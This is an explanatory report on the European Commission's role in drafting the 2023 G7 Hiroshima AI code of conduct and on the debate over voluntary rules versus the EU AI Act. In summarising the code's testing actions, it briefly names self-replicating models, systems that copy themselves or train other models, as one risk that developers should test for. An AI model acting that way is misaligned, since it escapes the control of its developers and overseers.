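# The European Commission's role in the G7 Hiroshima AI Process, 2023

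## How the Commission helped to write the G7 code

The Hiroshima AI Process is the joint work of the Group of Seven (G7) on rules for advanced artificial intelligence. The G7 leaders began it at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. On 30 October 2023 they endorsed eleven Guiding Principles for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and a voluntary code of conduct (the G7 code) that turns the principles into actions for developers. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), announced the idea of such a code, helped to draft it, ran a public survey on the principles and welcomed the result. At the time, the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, its binding law on AI.

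### The EU's seat in the G7

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the EU, which is a full member but isn't counted in the seven. According to the G7 Research Group's *Background Note and Facts about the EU's Role and Action* (2014), representatives of what was then the European Community first joined a summit in London in 1977, and at first spoke only on matters where the Community had exclusive power to act. From the Ottawa summit of 1981, the Commission took part in every working session. Two people now represent the EU: the president of the Commission and the president of the European Council, the body in which the national leaders meet. The communiqué issued at the end of a summit politically binds the EU as well as the countries. The presidency rotates each year among the seven countries, not the EU. Japan held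 it in 2023, so it set the timetable and chaired the meetings.

The EU also attends when G7 ministers meet without their leaders. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the EU alongside the seven countries at the September meeting on AI. The Commission therefore had its own seat when it worked on the code.

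The Commission's position on the AI Act was different. The Commission enforces EU law and negotiates trade for the member countries (Newsday, 2023). It also proposes new laws, but only the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, can pass them. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. When the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima two years later, RTÉ reported that members of the Parliament had just taken a first step on the text. The full Parliament was due to vote in June, before talks with the member states. Negotiators reached a political agreement only in December 2023, so the AI Act was not yet settled while the G7 was writing its code.

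Four members of the Commission had a part in the code. Ursula von der Leyen was president, a role that includes taking part in G7 meetings. Margrethe Vestager was executive vice-president for digital policy and commissioner for competition. Věra Jourová was vice-president for values and transparency, and Thierry Breton was commissioner for the internal market.

### From Hiroshima to Luleå

The summit ran from 19 to 21 May, and the G7 Research Group lists von der Leyen and Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, among the participants. In remarks that IEU Monitoring (2023) reprinted, von der Leyen called for "guardrails" on AI that would reflect democratic values. In their communiqué, dated 20 May, the leaders told the relevant ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text or images on request, and to hold their discussions by the end of the year.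 The ministers would have help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had already issued principles on AI, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). The leaders suggested topics such as governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They did not mention a code of conduct in the passage that Japan's ministry quotes.

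On 31 May 2023, Margrethe Vestager, the EU's tech chief, promised a draft of a voluntary AI code "within the next weeks" and hoped for a final version that industry could sign "very, very soon", The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023) reported. She was at a meeting in Luleå, Sweden, of the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology council* (2023) describes as a forum for coordinating EU and US approaches to trade and technology. In a tweet afterwards, she named watermarking and external audits as possible contents of the code. She wanted it quickly because the AI Act would take years to apply.

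The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, backed the plan and said the TTC could help to establish codes "open to all like-minded countries", according to Global News' *Could there be an AI code of conduct?*. Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Vestager already hoped for a wider agreement among the G7 countries and invited partners such as India and Indonesia, a group with about a third of the world's population. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who also spoke at Luleå, favoured the voluntary route because it would let everyone "move faster".

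It is hard to say how much of the later text goes back to this announcement, because none of the G7's published texts identifies which member drafted which line. The Commission wrote afterwards that it had "actively worked with key international partners" on the principles and the code ever since Luleå. It had raised the idea early, but Japan ran the process that turned it into a text. *Access Alert*, a note by the consultancy Access Partnership, described Japan's plan for an interim report to ministers in September, with a draft code on companies' basic responsibilities, disclosure and content management, followed by a consultation in Kyoto on 9 October. The G7 kept roughly to those dates.

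### Vestager leaves, Jourová takes over

It took three months, rather than the weeks Vestager had promised. On 7 September the G7's digital ministers met by video for an hour and, in the G7 (2023) ministers' statement, committed to developing guiding principles and a code for the leaders to discuss. They called the code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". They also listed ten possible principles, from safety measures before release to watermarking, most of which are recognisable in the final text. They left copyright and data protection for further thought, and by October an eleventh principle covered both.

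Vestager had gone on unpaid leave two days before that meeting. She was a candidate for the presidency of the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, and EU rules required her to step away from her duties until the finance ministers had chosen. Murphy, in *EU Commission vice president temporarily steps down*, reported that the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, took over competition and that Jourová took over digital policy, which is why Foo (2023), writing for Reuters that October, called Jourová the Commission's "digital chief". On 8 December the finance ministers backed Nadia Calviño of Spain instead, and Crofts (2023), in *Vestager to return to EU Commission*, reported that Vestager would return to her old post. Vestager had started the project, but Jourová held the digital portfolio during the consultation, the leaders' endorsement and the ministers' last meeting of the year.

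Jourová's role was most visible in Kyoto on 8 and 9 October, at the United Nations' yearly Internet Governance Forum. There she and Junji Suzuki, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, launched a consultation, according to EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023). Suzuki also presented the state of the talks in a special session on AI, where, according to his ministry's *Results of the Internet Governance Forum Kyoto 2023* (2023), panellists from outside the G7 also supported the process.

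### A survey of one week

In its notice about Kyoto, the Commission referred to a consultation on the code of conduct. But a few days later it consulted the public on the draft of the eleven principles, which G7 ministers had cleared for consultation. EU Reporter's *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence* carried the announcement, with statements from Jourová and Breton. Respondents did not see the code itself, which is much longer and more detailed.

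The accounting and consulting firm EY published its completed survey form, which shows the Commission's questions (EY 2023). The survey was available in English and ran from 13 October to 13:00 on 20 October 2023. The Commission stated in the introduction that the principles "have no impact on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act proposal" or on the negotiations about it. The answers would inform the EU's position in the G7.

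After some questions about the respondent, the Commission asked which organisations the principles should cover: developers, deployers (those who use AI systems), distributors or others. It then asked respondents to rate each principle from 1 ("not very important") to 5 ("very important"). Next, it asked how to monitor whether organisations followed the principles. Respondents could tick one or more of four answers: an internationally trusted organisation, national organisations, self-assessment, or no monitoring. They had 1,000 characters to explain that choice and 3,000 to suggest new principles or changes to the existing ones.

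The Commission told respondents that it would publish their contributions, with or without their names. It later described the principles as "informed by the results of a stakeholder survey". It does not seem to have published any totals, either for the ratings or for the question on monitoring, and without them nobody outside can tell what most respondents wanted or whether the answers changed a word. A few organisations posted their own replies:

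- EY wanted self-assessment combined with outside checks, and independent verification in some high-risk cases. It also wanted the principles to reach investors.
- Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, proposed an extra principle on involving affected communities in oversight, as Davies, in *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, explains.
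- The small technology firms behind European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *DIGITAL SME responds to G7 survey on Code of Conduct* asked for "even more ambition".
- The Irish Council for Civil Liberties doubted that a text without legal force could help people whom AI systems harm, according to Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*.

These replies come from organisations that chose to publicise them, so they cannot be assumed to represent the rest. The final list still had eleven principles and did not include the one that Connected by Data had proposed. The closest provision in the code is a new one-sentence request for developers to work with community groups when choosing which of the world's problems to tackle.

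Other G7 members also consulted on the draft. Jones Day's *Draft Principles on Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* (2023) reported that the US Patent and Trademark Office and the Departments of State and Commerce had sought comments on it. Japan's Cabinet Office held its own consultation from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*, so it closed six days after the leaders had endorsed the final text.

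The leaders of the G7 (2023) endorsed both documents on 30 October, ten days after the Commission's survey ended. They called on developers to commit to the code and told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year. Von der Leyen was one of the leaders who endorsed the statement. In the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), she asked developers to sign the code and put it into practice "as soon as possible".

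### What the eleven actions ask for

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. It lists actions, each with the wording of one of the Guiding Principles as its heading, followed by more detailed instructions. The code covers "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models, which are trained broadly enough to serve many tasks. *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (2023), a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, points out that the G7 did not conclusively define an advanced system.

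Under the first two actions, developers should test their systems for risks before and after release, partly through independent outsiders, and fix what they find. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults. The code lists seven kinds of risk to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harmful bias, threats to democratic values, and models that copy themselves or train other models. After release, developers should also watch for misuse and make it easy for outsiders to report weaknesses, for example by paying rewards.

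Four more actions concern transparency. Developers should publish a report with every significant new release, covering what the system can do, where it fails and the results of its safety tests (action 3). They should share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other companies, governments and researchers (action 4), disclose their policies for managing risk (action 5), and give users ways to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks (action 7).

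Action 6 calls for security against intruders and disloyal staff, above all for a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

The last four actions are looser. Developers should prioritize safety research (action 8) and uses of AI against problems such as climate change and disease (action 9), and support international technical standards (action 10). They should also manage the quality of their training data and protect personal data and intellectual property (action 11). Cleary Gottlieb found it unclear how companies were supposed to comply with action 11 in practice.

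### What changed from the October draft

The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), the text used for the survey, already included a short explanation of each principle, so it can be compared with the code. Some of the text added in the code is simply the extra detail that a code should have, but the changes do not all go in the same direction.

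| Subject | Draft principles, October 2023 | Final code, 30 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Advanced" AI systems | The "most advanced" AI systems |
| Testing | Internal and independent external tests | The same, plus the seven named risks, secure test environments and tests at several stages |
| Public reports | "Meaningful information" on each significant new release | The same, plus examples such as safety evaluations and red-teaming results |
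| Watermarks and similar marks | Develop and deploy them | Develop and deploy them "where technically feasible" |
| Training data | "Data input controls and audits", with support for transparency about datasets | "Data input measures and protections", with transparency as one possible measure |
| Systems nobody should build or deploy | Includes systems that "violate human rights" | Omits that phrase but keeps "substantial risks" to human rights |

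The G7 code gives companies workable guidance on testing, reporting and security, but leaves developers more discretion over watermarks and training data. The G7 dropped the word "audits" from the eleventh principle, and it appears nowhere in the code, although Vestager had suggested external audits at Luleå. The closest substitute is the independent external testing in the code's first action. The final Guiding Principles also have the narrower scope (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Advanced AI system*, 2023).

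The provisions on monitoring hardly changed between the October draft and the final code. In both, the G7 members promise, in the same words, to develop proposals with the OECD, GPAI and others for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" that would help organisations to "stay accountable". The only addition is a paragraph that encourages developers to set up internal rules and structures for AI, "including self-assessment mechanisms". Self-assessment was one of the four options in the Commission's survey, and the lightest apart from no monitoring. The G7 named no outside body to check on developers, set no date for the proposals, and specified no consequence for a company that commits to the code and then ignores it.

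The ministers met again by video on 1 December. *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that Suzuki chaired the part on AI and that the EU again participated. In their statement (G7, 2023), the ministers adopted the wider framework that the leaders had ordered, which consists of an OECD report on generative AI, the principles, the code, and joint projects, for instance against disinformation. They extended the eleven principles to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, as far as each one applies to them, and added a twelfth on digital literacy and responsible use. For 2024, when Italy would hold the presidency, they planned to seek support from more governments and companies and to list on a website the organisations that had committed to the code. They again promised a proposal for monitoring,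 and the OECD launched the resulting questionnaire for companies in February 2025.

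## The Commission's case: a stopgap and a way to spread EU rules

The Commission gave two reasons for wanting the G7 code. First, companies could follow a voluntary code immediately, whereas the AI Act would not apply for years. Second, a G7 code could spread the EU's ideas about AI to countries where EU law does not apply. When speaking about the code, Vestager mainly gave the first reason, Breton and von der Leyen mainly gave the second, and Jourová gave both.

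### A code while the law was on its way

On 31 May 2023, before the TTC meeting in Luleå began, Vestager told reporters that the AI Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which was "obviously way too late". "We need to act now," she added (Blenkinsop, *EU tech chief calls for voluntary AI code of conduct within months*). After the meeting, she promised a draft code of conduct within weeks and called generative AI "a complete game-changer" (Blenkinsop and Meijer, *EU's Vestager sees draft code of conduct on AI within weeks*).

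Vestager had good reason to think that faster negotiations would not solve the problem. She hoped for a deal on the AI Act by the end of 2023, but warned that even then the law would have no impact for another two or three years, Science|Business reported. Part of that delay was a grace period for companies to adapt (Liboreiro, 2023, *'We can't afford to wait'*). Vestager was worried about a technology that "develops by the month", and a voluntary code needs neither a vote in Parliament nor a grace period.

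She also wanted the governments to agree on specifics, since general statements would not be enough. She thought a code could come quickly while legislators worked on the AI Act and on rules in other places, such as Canada and India. Blinken made the same point about technology in general, saying there is "almost always a gap" between when a new technology affects people and when governments work out how to regulate it.

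Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, added a technical reason at Luleå. He said that no one really knows what an AI system can do until millions of people are using it, and that effective regulation would first require some kind of standards or evaluation. If he is right, work on testing under a voluntary code would serve as a stopgap and also produce methods that regulators could use once the law applied.

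Jourová took up the argument in Kyoto in October. Foo reported her as saying that a code of conduct was a strong basis for safety and would act as a bridge until regulation was in place. This is a paraphrase, so "bridge" may not have been Jourová's own word. She did not use it in the panel discussion on 8 October, according to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *Evolving Trends in Mis- & Dis-Information* (2023). But she could have used it in her opening statement, which appears in the Forum's *Opening Statements from Stakeholders* (2023), or when she spoke to Reuters on the sidelines.

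On the panel, Jourová described an earlier case in which the EU had moved from voluntary codes to a law. For some time it had relied on a code of conduct against hate speech and a code of practice against disinformation, both agreed with large technology companies. Then it passed the Digital Services Act, which is binding and carries penalties. The example partly supports the Commission's case, because the voluntary codes did not stop the EU from legislating. It is less reassuring about the waiting period, because Jourová said the companies cooperating under the disinformation code were still doing too little fact-checking in the smaller member states.

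### EU values beyond the EU

Breton made the argument about influence most plainly in the announcement of 13 October, carried by EU Reporter. He said he was pleased that the AI Act's key principles "serve as inspiration for international approaches" to regulating AI, and that this reflected "Europe's role as a global standard-setter". A month earlier, in his post *EU leadership in trustworthy AI*, he had used almost the same phrase, calling the Act "an inspiration for global rules and principles". That post did not mention the G7, so in October he was probably applying a general claim about the Act to the new principles rather than drawing a conclusion from comparing the two texts.

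Von der Leyen came to the same argument more gradually. At the Hiroshima summit in May, she devoted three sentences to AI, which IEU Monitoring reprinted. She wanted guardrails for developing AI "in the EU", and systems that were accurate, reliable, safe and non-discriminatory "regardless of their origin". Those standards would affect foreign companies selling to Europeans, but she did not propose rules for other countries or mention a code.

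By September, Ursula von der Leyen was more ambitious. In her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament, she called the AI Act a "blueprint for the whole world", according to Table.Media's *AI* (2023). She noted that seven large technology companies in the United States had already accepted voluntary rules, and said that AI companies in Europe would commit to the Act's principles before it came into force. She wanted to combine this work into "minimum global standards for safe and ethical use of AI" (The Next Web, 2023). When the G7 leaders endorsed the code on 30 October, she welcomed it in the Commission's press release as "reflecting EU values".

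Three days later she spoke at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. There, von der Leyen (2023), in *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, referred once to the Hiroshima process, as a debate that had helped to clarify what was needed, but did not mention the code. She proposed a system with four parts:

- independent scientists with the means to evaluate AI
- internationally accepted tests
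- routine reporting of serious incidents
- international alerts from trusted sources

The code also asks developers to test their systems and share information about incidents. But von der Leyen wanted binding rules as well, and public authorities with powers to intervene "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". She clearly did not intend the code to replace the AI Act.

Jourová's less self-congratulatory reason for seeking influence was that democracies had to make the rules together or they would end up taking rules from others. She told the Kyoto panel that this was why she was happy to work on the code within the G7. In a Reuters interview carried by Tuoi Tre News (2023), she compared her talks in Japan with a recent visit to China. With the Japanese, she said, "we do not have to explain to each other basic, basic things".

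The G7 members agreed on basic things but not on the form of regulation, because Japan was considering more flexible guidelines than the EU's. This disagreement is probably the best argument for a voluntary text, since the Commission could get every member to endorse the same list of actions for developers even though it could not persuade them all to pass an AI Act.

### Why a complement is different from a bridge

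In its press releases of 13 and 30 October, the Commission wrote that the principles and the code would "complement" the AI Act's binding rules, "at a global level" in the first release and "at international level" in the second. It did not call the code a bridge in either release. The EU needs a bridge only until its law applies, because companies that sell AI in the EU must then obey the law. A complement stays in use alongside the law and is most useful where the AI Act does not apply at all, for example to a Canadian developer with no business in the EU.

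The two purposes also call for different texts. A code meant as a bridge to the AI Act should resemble the Act as closely as possible, so that a company following it is ready when its legal duties begin. A code meant to complement the Act will probably be more general, because it has to suit governments that do not intend to copy the Act. One would judge the first by what companies did before the law applied, and the second by how many countries and companies outside the EU adopt it and whether they keep to it.

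A code can serve both purposes. The disinformation code that Jourová described came before the Digital Services Act, and in October 2023 she still spoke of it as operating alongside that law. The G7 ministers' plan to recruit more governments and companies during 2024 also suggests they wanted their code to last.

Von der Leyen separated the two purposes most clearly on 9 December, after negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act. In *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement*, von der Leyen (2023) offered companies the AI Pact, rather than the G7 code, for the period until the Act was fully applicable. She mentioned the code in a later paragraph on "global guardrails", along with the EU's work in the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G20 and the United Nations. So by the end of 2023 she was describing the code as a complement and the Pact as the stopgap.

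### Breton's AI Pact

Breton had announced the AI Pact on 24 May 2023, a week before the Luleå meeting, after talks in Brussels with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He said they had agreed that "we cannot afford to wait until AI regulation actually becomes applicable". He wanted all major AI companies to join, from inside and outside Europe. The same day, he told members of the European Parliament about an intermediate set of rules that would have the "broad outlines" of the AI Act and could include labels for AI systems.

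| | Vestager's code | Breton's AI Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 31 May 2023, with the US government | 24 May 2023, with Google |
| Partners | Governments first, then companies that choose to sign | Companies, working with the Commission |
| Content | A new text that governments negotiate | The principles of the AI Act |
| Aim | Safeguards while governments in several countries write laws | Early preparation for one law |
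| Once the AI Act applies | Can continue, above all outside the EU | Companies have to obey the Act itself |

Some observers saw the two schemes as rivals. Digital Watch's *Competing initiatives to engage with industry players* described the EU's various approaches to companies as "competing" and called the Pact the "antechamber" of the AI Act. The schemes did overlap. Two commissioners asked many of the same companies for voluntary promises within eight days of each other, and both said the law would come too late.

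There is little evidence of an actual contest, though. Digital Watch reported no quarrel between Vestager and Breton, and concluded that the initiatives had the same purpose, to prepare companies and foreign partners for the EU's rules. Its newsletter, *DW Weekly #114* (2023), also interpreted them together as a sign that the EU wanted to set a high global standard. Breton himself praised the G7 principles in October.

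The record suggests that the Commission ran the Pact and the G7 code as separate projects. Within about a week of the G7 ministers' September meeting, von der Leyen promoted the Pact in her State of the Union speech and Breton followed with his post. Neither his post nor her remarks on voluntary commitments mentioned the G7 code.

The Pact also attracted a different group of companies from those covered by the G7 code, which is for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. According to von der Leyen, about 100 companies had expressed interest in the Pact by December 2023. By 25 September 2024, over a hundred had signed its pledges, from sectors such as banking, healthcare and aeronautics (European Commission, *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges*, 2024). Even if the Pact prepared companies for the AI Act, the code could still act as a bridge in Vestager's wider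 sense, by covering the period before other countries had their own laws.

### Autonomy or partnership with the United States

*The EU's Response to the Fragmented Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (Giovanni Briganti Dini, 2025) gives a possible explanation for why the Commission described a joint project with the United States as a success for EU rules. Briganti Dini analysed what von der Leyen, Vestager, Breton and the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, said about AI in speeches and statements from 2019 to 2024, and compared the positions of different EU institutions and member states.

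Briganti Dini puts the Commission in two of his categories. "Europeanists" want the EU to regulate the large American platforms to protect people's rights and help European companies compete. "Atlanticists" accept that the EU cannot do without American technology any time soon, so they put partnership with the United States first and prefer lighter rules. The Commission was Europeanist in its strategy for "digital sovereignty", meaning more European control over technology, but Atlanticist in setting up the TTC with the US government. Briganti Dini found that the officials became more Atlanticist as relations improved under President Biden but never gave up their Europeanist principles, behaviour he calls hedging.

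In his account, the EU hedges because it depends almost entirely on American and Chinese technology. Its main source of power is therefore the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules have influence far beyond its borders because foreign companies want access to its large market. The AI Act was unfinished in 2023 and could not yet have this effect in full, but a G7 code offered some influence sooner.

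Briganti Dini noticed in other cases that when American and European policy moved closer together, EU officials celebrated the change as EU-led. He mentions the Hiroshima process only briefly, so applying his analysis to the code is an inference, but the pattern fits. Vestager announced the code at the TTC and wanted the EU and the United States to "take the lead with close friends". By October, Breton was presenting the G7 principles as a sign of European leadership.

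His categories may make the Commission look more divided than it was. Partnership with the US government was an alternative to autonomy, but it was also a way to gain influence and spread the Commission's own rules, because most of the leading AI developers were American.

The dependence he describes continues. At the G7 summit in June 2026, von der Leyen again urged the EU and the United States to work together on AI, saying they make up 70% of the world market, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. That same week, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models. Von der Leyen said it was in both sides' interest for their citizens and companies to be able to use the best models safely.

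### Did the influence run only one way?

On 13 October 2023, Breton said that the AI Act's principles were inspiring international approaches, and the Commission assured survey respondents that the G7 principles had "no impact" on the Act. These claims are logically compatible, because a draft law can influence a voluntary text without being changed by it. But the evidence for each claim is weaker than the Commission's confident wording suggests.

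Breton could point to overlap between the AI Act and the G7 code. Both cover risk assessment, data quality, transparency and security, which are among the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Jourová told the Kyoto panel that the EU was adding a chapter on generative AI to the Act, with labels for AI-generated text and images and watermarks for deepfakes (fake but realistic recordings or pictures). The code has similar provisions for marking content.

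However, Randi Michel of the White House National Security Council told the same panel that 15 leading companies had already promised the US government to develop ways of identifying AI-generated content. The G7 could therefore have got the idea from Washington as easily as from Brussels, and its published texts do not show which.

The assurance of "no impact" was legally correct, since a voluntary G7 text cannot amend a bill. But the G7 code may still have influenced the negotiators, who were working on the Act's rules for generative AI while the G7 was finishing its code on the same technology. They had also borrowed from an international text before. Briganti Dini notes that, at the request of most member states, the Act largely adopted the OECD's definition of AI, which was closer to the American one.

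The Commission hoped to use the G7 to spread the AI Act's principles, but France, a member of both the G7 and the EU, saw the forum as a route to lighter EU rules. In June 2023 President Emmanuel Macron and two of his ministers criticised the European Parliament's version of the Act as likely to stifle innovation in Europe. They called for more cooperation with the United States through the G7 and the OECD, which Briganti Dini classes as pushback against the Act.

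## The objections: too weak, a substitute for law, or a limit on it

Some civil liberties advocates and members of the European Parliament criticized the G7 code because they thought voluntary rules were too weak, or feared that governments would adopt them instead of a law. An American business group, by contrast, later complained that the EU was asking companies for more than the G7 had agreed.

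### No regulator and no court

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties made the first objection in October 2023, when it published its reply to the Commission's survey. Shrishak wrote for the group that the code would not be legally binding, so people harmed by an AI system could not complain to a regulator or go to court.

The group asked for two more principles. The first was that developers should not build or deploy systems that violate human rights, undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to safety. The G7 had already put this in the explanatory notes to its draft, but the group wanted it to be a separate principle. The second was that companies should withdraw a system from the market if they could not control its risks. The group also called for companies to disclose near misses as well as serious incidents, and for national and international monitoring bodies that would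 publish regular reports. The G7 leaders added neither principle, and the final code dropped the words "violate human rights" from the passage that the group had hoped to strengthen.

Shrishak had also told Bertuzzi in June 2023, in *The latest dimension of the global race for an AI governance framework*, that the G7's work "could have great value", because very few countries were preparing regulations of their own. In the same article Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, wanted binding rules and regulators willing to enforce them, saying that even the best laws are useless otherwise.

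Some members of the European Parliament were equally doubtful about self-regulation. The European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023) records their debate of 13 June, the day before the vote on Parliament's version of the AI Act. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members in charge of the text, said that "hoping that companies will self-regulate is not enough" to protect citizens. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, was proud that Parliament's version set legal limits for large models such as ChatGPT instead of leaving them to self-regulation. Neither criticized the planned code by name.

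Consumer groups from 14 European countries had a different proposal for the period before the AI Act applied. They urged national authorities to open investigations at once and enforce existing laws, according to BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023). Italy's data protection authority had shown that this could work by temporarily suspending ChatGPT over privacy violations. The service returned a few weeks later, after its developer, OpenAI, had made some improvements. So the EU did have some binding rules that applied to AI in 2023, although data protection law covers only some of the harms that AI can cause. The European authorities' joint task force on ChatGPT was also slow, Bertuzzi reported.

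The Commission replied that it never meant the code to stand alone. Late in the June debate, Vestager said that companies should be able to make voluntary commitments "at least until we have binding obligations", including on how they let third parties check their work. She also said that people would be safe only if the law's obligations became "a real thing on the ground". She thus agreed with the critics that a law was needed. Agence Europe reported after the December agreement that individuals can complain to a national authority if a company breaks the AI Act's rules, which fills part of the gap that Shrishak described.

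This is a good reply for people in the EU once the AI Act applies, but it does little for someone harmed by an AI system in 2024 or living in a country with no AI law. Until the Act applied, people in the EU had to rely on the existing laws that the consumer groups wanted to use. The outside checks that Vestager mentioned might also have helped, but the G7 named nobody to carry them out.

### An excuse to avoid binding rules

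Brando Benifei, who shared responsibility for the AI Act with Tudorache, raised a different worry in the June debate. He supported the AI Pact and the voluntary code only if nobody tried to use them to replace binding rules. Breton told the members that the Commission would accept no interference in the EU's democratic process from international bodies, other countries or private interests. Vestager assured them that nothing had the right to impede the Parliament's position in the coming negotiations.

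Benifei had some reason to worry. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Van Sparrentak told the group that members of Microsoft's ethics team had pressed her in March for voluntary rather than mandatory commitments. The figures show that companies had far more access than their critics, but not that they used it to promote the G7 code. During the later negotiations, Microsoft was trying to soften the law rather than do without one, for example by removing references to independent experts from the rules for foundation models.

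The clearest evidence for the objection came from France, Germany and Italy, which belong to both the EU and the G7. On 18 November 2023, nineteen days after the G7 leaders endorsed the code, the three governments circulated an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. It opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime. It suggested that these codes could build on the G7's Hiroshima principles and on Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged voluntary codes for AI systems that were not high-risk.

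The only compulsory part of their plan was that each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what a model can do, where it fails and how the developer tested it. A public body could check the cards, and companies could report one another for breaking the code. There would be no sanctions at first, but governments could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the problem, and only after a study of what had gone wrong.

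The three governments argued that the risks of AI come from its uses rather than from the technology. The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, said Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023). The governments also wanted the same rules for all developers. They thought lighter duties for small European firms could make customers trust those firms less, even if such duties might look like an advantage.

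Negotiators had been discussing a graduated approach, with stricter duties for models that could have a greater impact, and Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the paper a "U-turn". A Parliament official called it "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who worked on the Act, said more mildly that self-regulation did not do enough to address the concerns about such powerful systems (Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023)).

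A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) dismissed the proposal as "regulation-washing", meaning lofty principles with no outside check or sanctions. That is a little unfair, because the proposal allowed for both, though the check was optional and the sanctions were remote.

The negotiators settled the question in the first 22 hours of talks that began on 6 December. Agence Europe concluded that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". The terms appear in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, and they differ from the November paper on almost every point:

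| Subject | French, German and Italian paper | December 2023 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Codes of conduct, possibly following the G7 principles | Duties in the AI Act itself |
| Documents | A model card for every foundation model | Technical documentation and a detailed summary of the training content |
| Copyright | Not mentioned | Developers must comply with EU copyright law |
| Most powerful models | No separate tier | Extra duties to test the models, reduce systemic risks and protect them against attack |
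| Incidents | Companies can report breaches of the code | Developers must report serious incidents to the Commission |
| Penalties | None at first | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Negotiators used a threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training to identify the most powerful models, those that could pose "systemic risks". The law sets the duties for developers of these models, and codes kept a smaller role. Until there are official EU standards, developers may rely on a code of practice to help them meet those duties and show that they comply.

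The fear that the G7 code would replace law was reasonable, but this did not happen in 2023. Three governments used the G7's work as an argument against binding rules less than three weeks after endorsing it, and they lost. They would most likely have made the same proposal without the code. Their paper mentions it in only half a sentence, and Macron had been criticising the Parliament's version since June, months before the code existed. France also hoped that Mistral, a start-up founded in Paris that spring, would become a European rival to OpenAI.

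### A limit on what the EU may ask

Outside the EU, many governments preferred lighter rules in 2023. The EU and its member states sent officials to at least ten Asian countries to argue for laws like the AI Act, according to BusinessWorld's *EU’s AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*. Japan leaned towards softer rules. Singapore wanted to see how the technology developed before regulating it, and officials there and in the Philippines worried that hasty regulation might stifle innovation (South China Morning Post's *EU wants AI Act to be global benchmark*).

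In October, the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) were circulating a draft AI ethics guide to companies such as Meta, IBM and Google. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* described the draft as business-friendly and a setback for the EU. DW reported that ASEAN's digital ministers agreed on the voluntary guide in early 2024.

The US government was divided over AI legislation. When Vestager proposed the code, some Commerce Department officials supported legislation similar to the EU's, but national security and State Department officials feared that it would put the country at a competitive disadvantage, according to Tech Monitor. The United States also pushed to exclude private companies from the Council of Europe's planned treaty on AI, Bertuzzi reported. In August 2023 it sent European policymakers suggested edits to the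 AI Act. Under one of them, the experts checking foundation models would need only be "sufficiently" independent, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote, citing Politico.

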